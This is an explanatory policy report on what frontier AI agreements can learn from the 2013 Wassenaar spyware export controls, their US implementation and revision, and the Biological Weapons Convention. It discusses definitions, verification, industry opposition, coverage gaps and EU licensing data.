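# Lessons for frontier AI agreements from the 2013 spyware export controls and the Biological Weapons Convention

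## Why technology that can be copied is hard to control

Dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fermentation tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a program that breaks into computers can be used by a thief or by a company looking for its own weak spots. Governments limit the spread of such technology mainly through export controls, which are national rules about what may go abroad, and arms-control treaties, which are promises between states about what they will have and make. Both were developed around objects such as missiles and chemical plants, and they work less well on intangible technology, meaning software, data or know-how that people can send or copy without shipping an object.

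Two agreements have struggled in different ways to control technology that can be copied. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (42 today) that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use items, added certain hacking tools to its lists. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Their record matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments now use the same instruments to control it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it also required a company to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere.

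### How an export control works

An export control requires a licence before listed items go to a foreign country or person. Wassenaar issues no licences. Korzak (2025) writes in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* that the members agree on the lists by consensus, and each then applies them through its own law, with a great deal of discretion.

The parts of an export control system are easiest to see in the American one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department runs it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's duties depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

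A company that wants to sell a precision instrument to a buyer in Brazil first looks for it on the Commerce Control List, which gives a reason for controlling each item, such as national security or missile technology. If a chart of countries has an X in Brazil's row under that reason, the company needs a licence, unless a licence exception applies. An exception is a standing permission to ship without applying, on stated conditions. If the instrument is not on the list, the company can usually ship it freely. But it may not supply even unlisted goods to certain end uses or end users, such as a weapons programme or a firm that the government has blacklisted.

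Few US exports need a licence. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, report that 13.7 percent of US exports by value were on the control list in 2019, but only 0.4 percent, worth $6.3 billion, were exported under a licence. BIS approved about 85 percent of that year's applications for physical goods and denied about 1 percent. It returned the rest because they were incomplete or the sale needed no licence. The low refusal rate is weak evidence that the controls are lax, since exporters who expect a refusal tend not to apply.

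A company can also export without sending anything abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. Examples of releases in SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory, include ordinary events such as letting a foreign colleague read a specification, talking it through, and hands-on training with controlled equipment. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, US permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt. Fergusson and colleagues give two counts of the applications BIS reviewed in 2019, 1,124 and 1,320, and about 44 percent concerned Chinese nationals.

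The owner of controlled intangible technology can usually end the export controls on it by publishing it. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the US rule, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. Posting it on an open website is enough, as is submitting a manuscript to a journal for publication. A related exemption protects fundamental research whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

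The exemption for published material has two exceptions. Certain encryption software stays under control after publication, and so do files that a 3D printer or computer-guided machine tool can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. Both exceptions cover files that work as soon as someone runs them, which suggests that regulators will limit the exemption when a publication is more a tool than an idea.

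### How a treaty differs

As Korzak points out, Wassenaar covers the transfer of listed items but not their development, production, possession or use. A member state may commission spyware, stockpile it and use it against its own citizens without breaching its Wassenaar commitments. An arms-control treaty, by contrast, limits what the government itself may do. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, and the START treaties limited how many long-range nuclear weapons Washington and Moscow could hold.

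A state can enforce export controls against its own companies with customs officers, investigators and, in the United States, prison sentences of up to 20 years, but no one has that power over a state that breaks a treaty. Other states first have to find out, and then persuade one another to act. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements on this point. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and a similar body inspects chemical ones. Even the IAEA can only report what it finds, leaving sanctions to the UN Security Council. The bioweapons treaty has no formal inspection process and relies on commitments, consultation and information that states volunteer.

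Export controls also depend on which countries take part. COCOM, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, let its members block one another's sales to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar's members gave up that power, and several important suppliers, including China and Israel, never joined.

### What changes when the controlled thing is a file or a skill

Inspectors can visit physical goods. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them on goods that had already shipped. The agency also detained 705 shipments and seized 232. The checks are few compared with the roughly 30,500 licence applications it processed in calendar 2025, but an inspector who finds a machine in the right factory knows it is not somewhere else.

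An inspection that finds a file on the authorised server doesn't show whether there are copies elsewhere. Emailing a file leaves the sender with the original and gives the recipient a perfect copy, and either can make another in seconds. Bromley and Maletta (2018), in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, note that such transfers can leave no clear physical footprint, which makes them harder to stop and harder to prove in court. Enforcement therefore relies on companies and laboratories to police themselves by logging each controlled file that crosses a server and checking the nationalities of audience members before a talk. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds the same problem with AI models, which almost always move electronically, so detecting a breach may take an audit with digital forensics.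 Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, concludes that one country acting alone is unlikely to contain AI models that anyone may download.

Skill, by contrast, copies slowly and badly, though customs can't stop it from crossing borders in people's heads. Bromley and Maletta looked at past cases of weapons proliferation and concluded that technical data often had limited effect without hands-on help, and that both often had limited effect without controlled physical goods. This is the best argument that intangible technology is easier to govern than it looks, because a government that can't stop a blueprint from spreading may still be able to restrict the engineers or machines needed to use it.

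How hard a copyable technology is to control depends on what else someone needs to use the copied file. A centrifuge drawing is useless without a great deal of metalwork and experience, while a finished hacking tool needs little more than a laptop and a target. The weights of an AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training, fall somewhere in between. Whoever has them can run the model without knowing how to train one, but running a large model takes a lot of hardware.

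Software is also hard to control because attackers and defenders often need the same tool. Security researchers usually show that a flaw is real by writing a small program that exploits it, which Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, call the best way to demonstrate a flaw concretely. An attacker may use exactly the same code. For many physical goods, a technical threshold, such as the precision of a machine tool, helps separate military from civilian demand. In the spyware debate, Korzak writes, it proved hard to find a workable definition that separated defensive tools from intrusive ones.

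### Two ways to write the rule

Drafters can define what they control by what it does or by its intended use. Wassenaar's 2013 entry took the first approach and centred on "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a device's defences to take or change data or to alter how programs run. The Biological Weapons Convention took the second. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that no peaceful purpose justifies, without listing specific germs. This approach is called the general purpose criterion.

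Capability wording is easier to apply because an official compares the product with the entry, and no one has to prove what the seller or buyer intended. But it also covers every innocent tool with the same function. The wording also becomes outdated, and Ruohonen and Kimppa describe control regimes as constantly racing to keep their lists up to date with new technology. In the Helsinki Commission's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), a briefing for a US government body, a Carnegie Endowment analyst explained that broad language survives technical change but requires exporters to trust the government not to apply it in full, while narrow language requires less trust but has to be revised sooner. Revision is slow because every Wassenaar member has to agree to it.

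The Biological Weapons Convention bans work on pathogens according to its purpose, so it spares vaccine makers and covers pathogens that no one had imagined when the treaty was signed. But purpose is hard to prove, because an inspector can't see it by examining a flask. Quantity provides some evidence, since a tonne of anthrax has no plausible medical use. It doesn't help with software, because anyone with one copy of a file can make more.

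Real regimes define what they control by both purpose and capability. Governments have added end-use rules, which depend on purpose, to lists of controlled capabilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans by purpose but also names particular chemicals, which gives its inspectors something to count. AI policy already faces the same choice. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes rules that use computing power to define dangerous AI, arguing that targeting, autonomy and cyber operations can run on modest hardware with good algorithms and data. It proposes a definition based on intent, demonstrated capability and the laws of war. Intent would be hard to prove, as it is under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the proposed remedy, live adversarial testing, helps only where someone has access to the system.

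### Four questions to put to any control

Whether either agreement failed is disputed. According to Korzak, the spyware controls cover a very small part of the market, and the United States did not adopt them until 2021. Researchers at SIPRI nonetheless credit the combination of export controls and sanctions with "significant results" against spyware, which makes it hard to tell how much the export controls contributed. Wasil and colleagues judge that the lack of verification undermined the bioweapons treaty, and they cite the secret Soviet programme that defectors eventually exposed. The treaty's defenders can answer that nearly every state has joined and that no government openly claims a right to such weapons. Critics are asking whether the rule caught its worst offender, while defenders are asking whether the world would be worse without it.

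A more useful question is where a control fails. Four kinds of failure recur, and each can be written as a question answered on a scale.

| Failure mode | Question | Repeats | Partly repeats | Avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition failure | Does the wording catch the dangerous activity, and little else, as the technology changes? | It catches much harmless work, misses the main danger or is already out of date | The errors are serious, but exemptions or regular updates correct many of them | Errors are few and minor |
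| Verification gap | Can anyone discover a breach without taking the violator's word? | No reliable method exists | A method works for some breaches, or exists but lacks a real-world trial | Working methods would reveal a serious breach in time to respond |
| Industry opposition | Can the firms or researchers who bear the cost change or stop the rule? | They force its withdrawal, or delay it for years | They win narrower terms, but the core survives | The rule takes effect largely as drafted, at real cost to them |
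| Coverage gap | Can someone get the same thing from a supplier, place or publication outside the rule? | Yes, easily | Yes, but in a worse, dearer or slower form | Those under the rule control nearly all the supply |

American law has included a version of the coverage question since 1969, when Congress told the government to weigh "foreign availability". Under the current test, a control is pointless if buyers can get enough goods of comparable quality abroad. The verification question is just as serious for physical goods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that controls on AI chips work only if someone can check how a chip is used after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power, and that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

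The four answers also conflict with one another. Narrower wording reduces industry opposition but lets through more of the dangerous items. Recruiting more states closes coverage gaps, but under a consensus rule it also adds governments that can block an update. A lack of industry opposition is also ambiguous, since firms have no reason to fight a rule that restrains nothing. In the last column of the table, a control therefore counts as having avoided industry opposition only if it imposed a real burden.

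## The 2013 intrusion-software controls and why the United States withdrew its rule

Governments took up the problem of commercial spyware after the Arab Spring uprisings, which began at the end of 2010. Reports then linked three European companies, Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team, to human rights abuses by the governments that bought their products. According to Korzak, these reports led to a campaign for limits on sales and exports.

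The products had little in common with the cheap spying programs that anyone could buy online. *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Collin Anderson's paper for the digital-rights group Access Now, compares BlackShades, which cost $40 for unlimited use, with Gamma's FinFisher line, which cost at least €1,170 for each device under watch. Buyers also got extensive service. In June 2010 Gamma and a partner firm negotiated a contract in Oman for a system that inserts spyware into ordinary files as people download them, with 45 billable days of work included. According to Anderson, the same system covered every internet user in Turkmenistan.

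Existing export controls covered these products only incidentally. Britain reportedly controlled FinFisher in 2012 because it contained encryption, not for its ability to spy. Britain therefore proposed that Wassenaar control hacking systems directly, and France proposed an entry on equipment for monitoring whole networks. The members adopted both in December 2013. Britain and France continued this work by launching the Pall Mall Process in 2024. According to *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), it produced a voluntary code of practice for states in April 2025.

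The French entry caused little trouble, partly because its drafters defined it narrowly. It covers a system only if the system works on a network that carries the traffic of a whole city or country, extracts and indexes the content of messages, searches by personal details such as a name or phone number, and maps a person's relationships. The British entry instead described a kind of behaviour that is common in ordinary software.

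### The definition, clause by clause

Under the 2013 text, a program counts as "intrusion software" if it gets past a computer's defences and then does one of two things.

Getting past the defences means that the program is "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, which keep a machine from running code it shouldn't. One countermeasure stops instructions from running if they are stored in memory meant for data, another shuffles where programs sit in memory so that an attacker can't predict their locations, and a third, the sandbox, confines a program to a sealed-off area. "Specially designed" has a technical meaning in export control. Anderson explains that it covers items that have the properties responsible for meeting the control's description, so a tool that merely happens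 to be useful for a break-in is less likely to count.

The program must also either take or change data on the device, or modify the "standard execution path" of another program so that it runs instructions from outside. Many break-ins work the second way. For example, a document reader normally just displays a file, but a malicious file can make it run instructions that the attacker has hidden inside. Notes to the definition exempt debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), copy-protection software, and tracking software that owners install to recover lost devices.

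Having defined intrusion software, the drafters left it off the control list. They listed three things related to it:

- systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software;
- software specially designed for the same tasks;
- technology, meaning technical data and assistance, for developing intrusion software.

A British official gave the reasons for this two-step structure in the Wassenaar Arrangement's slide presentation *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Each piece of intrusion software is different, so a list could not describe them. And if the software itself needed a licence, anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border might be committing an export offence.

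Anderson's product-by-product review of Gamma's catalogue shows how the structure works. FinSpy, the program that sits on the target's phone or computer, is intrusion software and needs no licence. FinSpy Agent, the console from which an officer runs it, needs one because it operates intrusion software. So do FinFly ISP, the device that plants the spyware in downloads, and FinUSB, which infects a computer through a USB port. A government that buys only FinSpy can't install or control it.

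The third item on the list, the technology control, doesn't fit this scheme well. It covers the know-how for writing attack code, while the other two cover the tools that support an attack and not the code itself. An exporter could send a foreign colleague an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) without a licence, but might need one to explain how to build it. Much of the later dispute was about this point.

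### The American proposal

The European Union (EU) adopted the 2013 changes in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). On 20 May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to adopt them in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) and allowed 60 days for comments. US law did not require BIS to consult anyone, since rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt from the usual procedure. BIS said it asked for comments because the impact of the rule was "unknown to BIS".

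The draft rule copied the Wassenaar definition and added strict licensing terms. Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada, and nearly all licence exceptions would be unavailable, apart from exports to or for the US government. BIS would favourably review applications for US companies and their subsidiaries outside countries of concern, for business partners under contract in friendly countries, and for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge the rest case by case, considering human rights among other factors.

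Items that "have or support rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities" faced a presumption of refusal, whoever the buyer was. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which no fix exists yet. BIS defined neither term. It could also require applicants to hand over the source code that carried out the controlled functions.

BIS expected the burden to be light because it believed that its encryption controls already covered most of these products. But products under those controls were usually exported under a licence exception, which the draft rule removed for hacking tools. BIS said it would compensate by issuing broad licences. Companies would still have lost a standing permission and had to rely on officials to keep that promise.

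The draft also explicitly covered two things that had little to do with Gamma or Hacking Team: penetration-testing products, which hired testers use to attack a company's own network and find its weak spots, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

### Almost 300 comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments, which it summarized six years later in *Information Security Controls* (2021). Commenters objected that the entries were too broad and gave technically inaccurate descriptions of what the government wanted to control. Their other main objections were that the licences would heavily burden legitimate business that makes networks safer, and that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple security research.

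BIS had published guidance saying it knew of no defensive products, other than penetration-testing tools, that the rule would cover, and inviting examples. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, supplied several in his comment (Bratus 2015). Antivirus companies run captured malware inside a sandbox built to communicate with it, and the control list included software specially designed to "communicate with" intrusion software. Cisco, the network equipment maker, had just released a tool that broke into the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover the victim's decryption key. That tool met the definition of intrusion software, so software for delivering it would need a licence. Training courses in which students attack deliberately weak programs would also fall under the control.

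Many of the graduate students in his own laboratory were foreign nationals, and confidentiality agreements covered much of their work on flaws in commercial equipment. Under the deemed-export rule, he might also need a licence to tell a foreign student about an unpublished technique. The exemption for published research would not have helped, because the agreements forbade publication.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, complained in *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015) that BIS had merely repeated the control lists' technical language and never stated its aim, so readers had to guess which products it meant to control. As evidence of the confusion, EFF noted that the draft had needed guidance with 32 questions and answers. It also argued that the draft was probably unconstitutional, both as a restraint on speech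 and as a criminal law too vague for an ordinary person to follow. The government gave up the draft the same year, according to Korzak, so no court ever ruled on the constitutional question.

### The trouble with "standard execution path"

Most of the comments were about consequences. Bratus also made a more basic argument that December in a two-page paper, *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015). The drafters had wanted a purely technical test that left out intent, but he argued that the test they wrote still depends on it.

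His argument starts from the word "standard". A program's code contains every execution path the program can take, including the ones attackers use, and nothing in it marks one path as standard. An examiner therefore can't identify the standard path by reading the code, as the definition requires. A specification could identify that path, but it only describes what the developers intended.

How often a program does something doesn't show whether its developers intended it, since a well-made program has to handle rare events correctly, and many programs keep obscure features for the sake of old systems. Attackers like those features. Bratus's example is Shellshock, a flaw discovered in 2014 in a widely used command program. Some developers of similar features explained more than 20 years later that they had not meant them to work that way. An examiner can't determine the intention by analysis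 either, because computer science has no general method for finding out what a program is supposed to do.

In effect, the definition describes intrusion software as software that makes a program do something its programmers didn't intend. That covers most of what defenders do. The earlier article *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts and alters how other programs run, which engineers use to patch and monitor them. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path.

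Bratus thought that requiring the program to defeat countermeasures narrowed the definition very little. Researchers and software companies care mainly about exploits that can get past modern defences, because the others are already solved problems. Rescue tools for ransomware also have to defeat countermeasures, because ransomware protects itself against removal.

The argument is sound, but it proves less than Bratus wanted. Law is full of categories that no machine could apply, and officials can classify clear cases without a formal theory of software. When a document makes a reader program launch the Windows calculator, the usual harmless way to demonstrate a flaw, nobody doubts that the program has left its standard path. The argument does establish that the boundary is a matter of opinion, which is a serious defect when a wrong guess can be a crime, and worse for people who work alone.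 Writing for Microsoft, Goodwin, Griffin and colleagues (2016) observed in *Rethinking Intrusion Software* that many small innovators and researchers can't afford export lawyers.

The 2013 definition also depends on what the attacked program's developers intended. A human rights control should instead depend on the purposes of the company selling the tool and the police force buying it, which the definition ignores.

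Bratus and his colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration" instead of intrusion. Their entry would cover software designed to send data off a computer without the informed permission of the user, the administrator or whoever created the data. This describes what spyware does more directly, and it exempts firewalls and patches without a special note. But it would miss software that sabotages a machine without stealing anything. It also depends on whether someone gave permission, which is at least the right test for spyware, but an examiner can't see that in the code.

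### The case for the 2013 text

Negotiators of the entry said critics had misread it. Several told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they had aimed at large commercial systems such as FinFisher and did not want to control the exploits, rootkits and malware that researchers exchange. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* gives a similar account from officials who helped draft the controls. The group supported the controls but still had worries about the entry on technology.

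Anderson made the fullest defence of the controls. After comparing the text with sales brochures and manuals, he found it "narrowly-tailored" to products whose only purpose was surveillance. He thought the entry did not cover exploits or the trade in them, because an exploit is only one way for intrusion software to get in and neither delivers nor operates the spyware. Metasploit, a popular free framework for testing networks, fell under Wassenaar's general exemption for software that anyone can get without restriction and install without much help from the seller. FinFisher did not qualify, because it was sold only to governments and came with resident engineers. Customers' dependence on the seller also made enforcement easier than usual for software, since a company that services its product for years can see where it ends up.

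Anderson and Bratus both warned that interpreting the controls to cover standalone exploits would stifle research, and Anderson urged governments not to interpret them that way. They disagreed about whether officials could be trusted to read the text narrowly.

The evidence mostly favours Bratus on this. Just Security's contributors accepted the negotiators' account of their aims but argued that the wording did not achieve them. They asked how a line of code that installs a rootkit differs, for legal purposes, from one that installs FinFisher. The United States then based its draft rule on a broad reading of the entry, as Anderson had feared. Even the entry's British sponsors did not limit it to spyware for police forces. The 2017 slides list penetration-testing software alongside the law-enforcement toolkit as an example of a controlled item. Free versions were exempt, but professional tools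 sold to selected customers were not. The negotiators were right, though, that the entry did not directly control exploits, and the critics who said it did were wrong.

### Back to Wassenaar

The United States chose to renegotiate the international text, which meant persuading every other member, instead of only rewriting its own draft rule. In a March 2016 letter, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States had proposed "to eliminate the controls on technology" for developing intrusion software (quoted in Maurer 2016).

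The members turned this down at their December 2016 meeting. Federal Times, a newspaper for US government employees, reported that the Americans had won only a tighter description of the listed tools. Katie Moussouris, a security entrepreneur who had joined the US delegation as an industry expert, called the result a "bummer" and said the rule as it stood would hold up "the internet's firefighters". She also said that work in an international body takes time.

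The text now covers tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of tools for its "operation" or for "communication with" it. The narrower wording helped somewhat, because a sandbox that exchanges signals with captured malware communicates with it but doesn't command it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for the 2016 meeting records the amendment.

A year later the members agreed to two more changes, listed in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) that December. A new note to the software entry exempts products that only provide updates, so long as the owner or administrator of the receiving system has authorised them. New notes to the technology entry exempt "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. They also exempt "cyber incident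 response", the exchange of information needed to deal with an attack. Governments kept the right to check that people who use these exemptions qualify for them.

The United States had asked for the technology control to be abolished but got exemptions from it instead. The exemptions help people who report flaws nearly as much as abolition would have, while the control still applies to people who develop spyware, so the compromise was arguably a better rule than abolition.

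### The rule of 2021

BIS published its new rule on 21 October 2021, and it took effect on 19 January 2022. The rule adopted the amended Wassenaar entries and dropped the presumption of refusal. It also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send the listed tools to most of the world without applying for a licence.

The exception has limits that depend on who is receiving the tool:

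- No one may use it for countries under US embargo.
- It generally excludes government bodies in a long list of countries that raise security or weapons concerns, and people acting on behalf of those bodies.
- In a shorter list of countries, which includes China and Russia, it excludes private recipients too, unless they are US subsidiaries, banks, insurers or medical institutions, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
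- It is void everywhere if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's authorisation.

The last condition is close to the test Bratus and his colleagues proposed in 2014. It depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer, whereas the 2013 definition depended on what a program's developers intended.

BIS also reversed its treatment of products that contain encryption. The 2015 draft would have moved them out of the encryption category, where they qualified for a generous exception. The 2021 rule keeps them in that category as long as the encryption works, so the new entries barely affect many commercial penetration-testing products. The limits on private recipients do not apply to deemed exports, so Bratus could discuss a technique with a Chinese graduate student who is not acting for the Chinese government.

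This time BIS did estimate the impact. It expected 170 extra licence applications a year, at a cost of 84 hours of paperwork, or $2,520. The estimate leaves out what companies spend on lawyers and on working out whether they need a licence, and BIS had no trade data for the new categories, so part of it is guesswork. Even so, by this estimate the rule places very little burden on the industry that fought the first one. The rule isn't simple, however. The official guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), has 34 questions, two more than the guidance that EFF had cited as proof of confusion.

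### One flaw report under both rules

Suppose an independent researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a router made by a Japanese company. She wants the company to fix it, so she writes privately to its security team. She attaches a description of the flaw, a working exploit to prove it is real, notes on how to make the exploit succeed every time against the router's defences, and an unpublished tool she built to generate and deliver such exploits.

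| What she sends | 2015 proposal | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the flaw and its cause | No licence | No licence |
| Working exploit code | No licence | No licence |
| Notes on making the exploit reliable | Licence needed, probably with a presumption of refusal | No licence, because this is vulnerability disclosure |
| Tool for generating and delivering exploits | Licence needed, probably with a presumption of refusal | No licence under the ACE exception |

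Both rules allow her to send the exploit. The 2015 guidance, quoted by Bratus, said the rule would not control samples, proofs of concept, or information about a flaw and its causes. But it would control "technical data to create a controllable exploit", meaning one that can reliably beat a system's defences.

Her notes fit that description. The company needs them because engineers tend to put off fixing a flaw that attackers can't exploit reliably. Since the company had no fix when she wrote, the exploit was a zero-day, and the presumption of refusal would probably have applied. The favourable treatment for business partners would not have helped her, because it required a contract with a US company and did not override the presumption.

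Her one way round the licence would have been to post everything on an open website, because US export controls don't cover published technology. The Japanese engineers could have read it there, but so could any criminal. The draft therefore required permission for responsible private disclosure but not for dangerous publication. BIS surely didn't intend this result, which follows from combining a control on know-how with an exemption for publication. Any rule for AI models that keeps a similar exemption could have the same effect.

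The 2021 rule solves her problem. If the router's maker were Chinese, she could still send everything without a licence, since the exception covers vulnerability disclosure to private companies in China. If the recipient were a Chinese government agency, she would need a licence for the tool but not for the notes, because the Wassenaar exemption covers the notes whoever receives them.

If she writes to a fellow researcher who studies such flaws but is not responsible for fixing this one, the 2022 guidance does not treat her message as vulnerability disclosure. The exemption for fundamental research may cover the work if she means to publish it, and otherwise the ACE exception covers it for most countries. She would probably need a licence to send either the notes or the tool to a private researcher in China. Bratus had argued that security advances through this kind of exchange between researchers,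 but the amended rule protects it less than it protects a report to a manufacturer.

### What Wassenaar got wrong and what Washington got wrong

Some of the faults were in the Wassenaar text. The phrase "standard execution path", the wording about tools that "communicate with" intrusion software, and the technology control with no exemption for reporting software flaws all came from there. Every member that adopted the 2013 text adopted these faults with it.

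The United States, not Wassenaar, added the presumption of refusal, the undefined terms "rootkit" and "zero-day", and the demand for source code. It also allowed almost no exceptions. Wassenaar exempts software on general sale, which was one of Anderson's reasons for calling the text narrow, but the 2015 US draft withdrew the matching American exception for hacking tools. The deemed-export rule, which alarmed universities, is also US law and is not in the Wassenaar entry.

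The American additions seem to have provoked most of the opposition, since the EU applied the same definition from 2014 without a comparable backlash. Korzak notes that the EU had its own reason to act, because several of the companies behind the scandals were European. European interpretation was also milder in places. iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls* reports that British guidance exempted exploit demonstrations that open the calculator, while Bratus read the American guidance as covering them.

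There were disputes in Europe too. The same British guidance angered security researchers, and a student at the University of Northumbria had to publish his dissertation with parts missing because the university's ethics board thought they might fall under the Wassenaar definitions. EFF believed the board was mistaken, so the case is better evidence that the definitions were vague than that they were too broad. In 2016, Goodwin and colleagues offered a less flattering explanation for the calm: governments were barely applying the control, which would limit opposition whatever its wording. They wrote that governments that had adopted it were either exempting large parts of the industry, sometimes through private decisions for a handful of companies, or doing little or no licensing.

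The amendments did not settle Bratus's complaint about the definition. They left the phrase "standard execution path" unchanged, and the 2021 rule relied on the definition already in US regulations. The rule was tolerable because it had exemptions based on purpose, which covered fixing a flaw, responding to an attack and acting with the owner's authorisation. The drafters had started with a test of capability to avoid judging anyone's purpose, but by 2021 officials were judging purposes anyway.

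The renegotiation took up only part of those eight years. Wassenaar members had agreed on the last of the changes by December 2017, and BIS took almost four more years to write them into American law. Until then the United States, which had joined the consensus in 2013, had no specific control on the systems Britain had set out to restrict.

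## What the spyware controls did after they were amended

The 2013 controls were meant to keep hacking tools away from governments that would use them against journalists and dissidents. Buyers and sellers keep these sales secret, so nobody can count them before and after. The evidence is indirect and comes from a survey of the companies, the licences that European governments grant and refuse, and the cases that reporters and a parliamentary inquiry uncovered.

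### Where the companies are

For the SIPRI survey in *Export Controls and Spyware*, Bromley and Maletta (2025) looked for companies active in August 2025 that make any of seven kinds of covert surveillance tool, from phone-tracking equipment to systems that watch a whole network. They started from earlier studies of the industry, then checked websites and sales brochures. They counted a company only if it or two independent sources described its product in matching terms. They assigned each company to the country where it mainly produces, since export law would most likely apply there, and ignored sales offices and subsidiaries.

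Researchers found 188 surveillance companies in 31 states, of which 43, in 18 states, make spyware. Israel has 11 of the spyware makers, Italy nine and India five, together 58 percent of the 43. The United States has the most surveillance companies, 35, but only one of them makes spyware. These are minimum figures, since sources on Chinese and Russian companies are scarcer than on Western ones. The figures also don't show how much each company sells.

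Export controls formally cover nearly all of these companies. At least 22 states outside Wassenaar, including Israel, use its dual-use list or the EU's version of it. These states and Wassenaar's 42 members are home to 95 percent of the companies, and the other ten companies are in China. But a state can adopt the list and still approve every sale. Only 43 states have committed to using export controls against human rights abuses, by belonging to the EU or endorsing one of three voluntary agreements. They are home to 68 percent of the surveillance companies but, according to SIPRI's country table, only 20 of the 43 spyware makers. Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates have not made this commitment.

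### Licences granted and refused

Bromley and Maletta also compiled the EU's licensing figures. The 2022 column shows the number of applications, while the earlier columns show the number of licences. A dash means the item was not yet on the EU's list.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone interception or jamming equipment | 98 | 111 | 168 | 127 | 31 | 24 | 96 | 216 |
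| Network surveillance systems | 10 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Tools for intrusion software | 7 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Communications monitoring software | – | – | – | – | – | – | 6 | 28 |
| Digital forensics tools | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Refusals, all categories | no data | 17 | 34 | no data | 81 | 32 | 35 | 37 |

The best evidence that the controls stopped anything is the number of licences refused, which totals 236 over the six years with figures. In 2019 European governments refused 81 licences and granted 44, and in 2017 they refused 13 for intrusion-software tools and granted 16. By comparison, the American refusal rate for physical goods in 2019 was about 1 percent. However, buyers affected by a European refusal may have found another supplier.

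The figures don't show what the licensed products were. Some governments use the intrusion-software entry for advanced penetration-testing tools and exploits, so a high figure for one year may reflect more spyware or more security testing. The figures also omit sales that needed no licence. At least 15 companies in the EU make digital forensics tools, which extract data from seized phones, yet governments reported only two applications in two years. Bromley and Maletta suspect that companies are selling versions that fall below the list's technical thresholds.

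Reporting is also incomplete. Bromley and Brockmann (March 2026) noted in *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* that only 14 of the 27 EU governments had supplied data for 2022 and 2023. The EU now publishes the destinations, but readers can't match a destination to the government that approved the sale or to the type of tool.

Human Rights Watch tried to fill the gap by asking all 27 EU governments for their records. About half replied, according to Quartz (2026). The Record reports that France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are all known exporters, refused or ignored the request. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the data it received include exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan in 2022, and of interception systems from Poland to Rwanda in 2023. Under EU rules, governments should refuse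 a licence where there is a clear risk of internal repression. Both sales went to the kind of buyer that prompted the controls, though they don't prove that anyone misused the tools.

### Ways round a licence

Israel is the largest gap in the controls. It has a quarter of the world's known spyware makers and applies the Wassenaar list voluntarily, but Korzak finds its controls on intrusion software less strict than the 2013 text.

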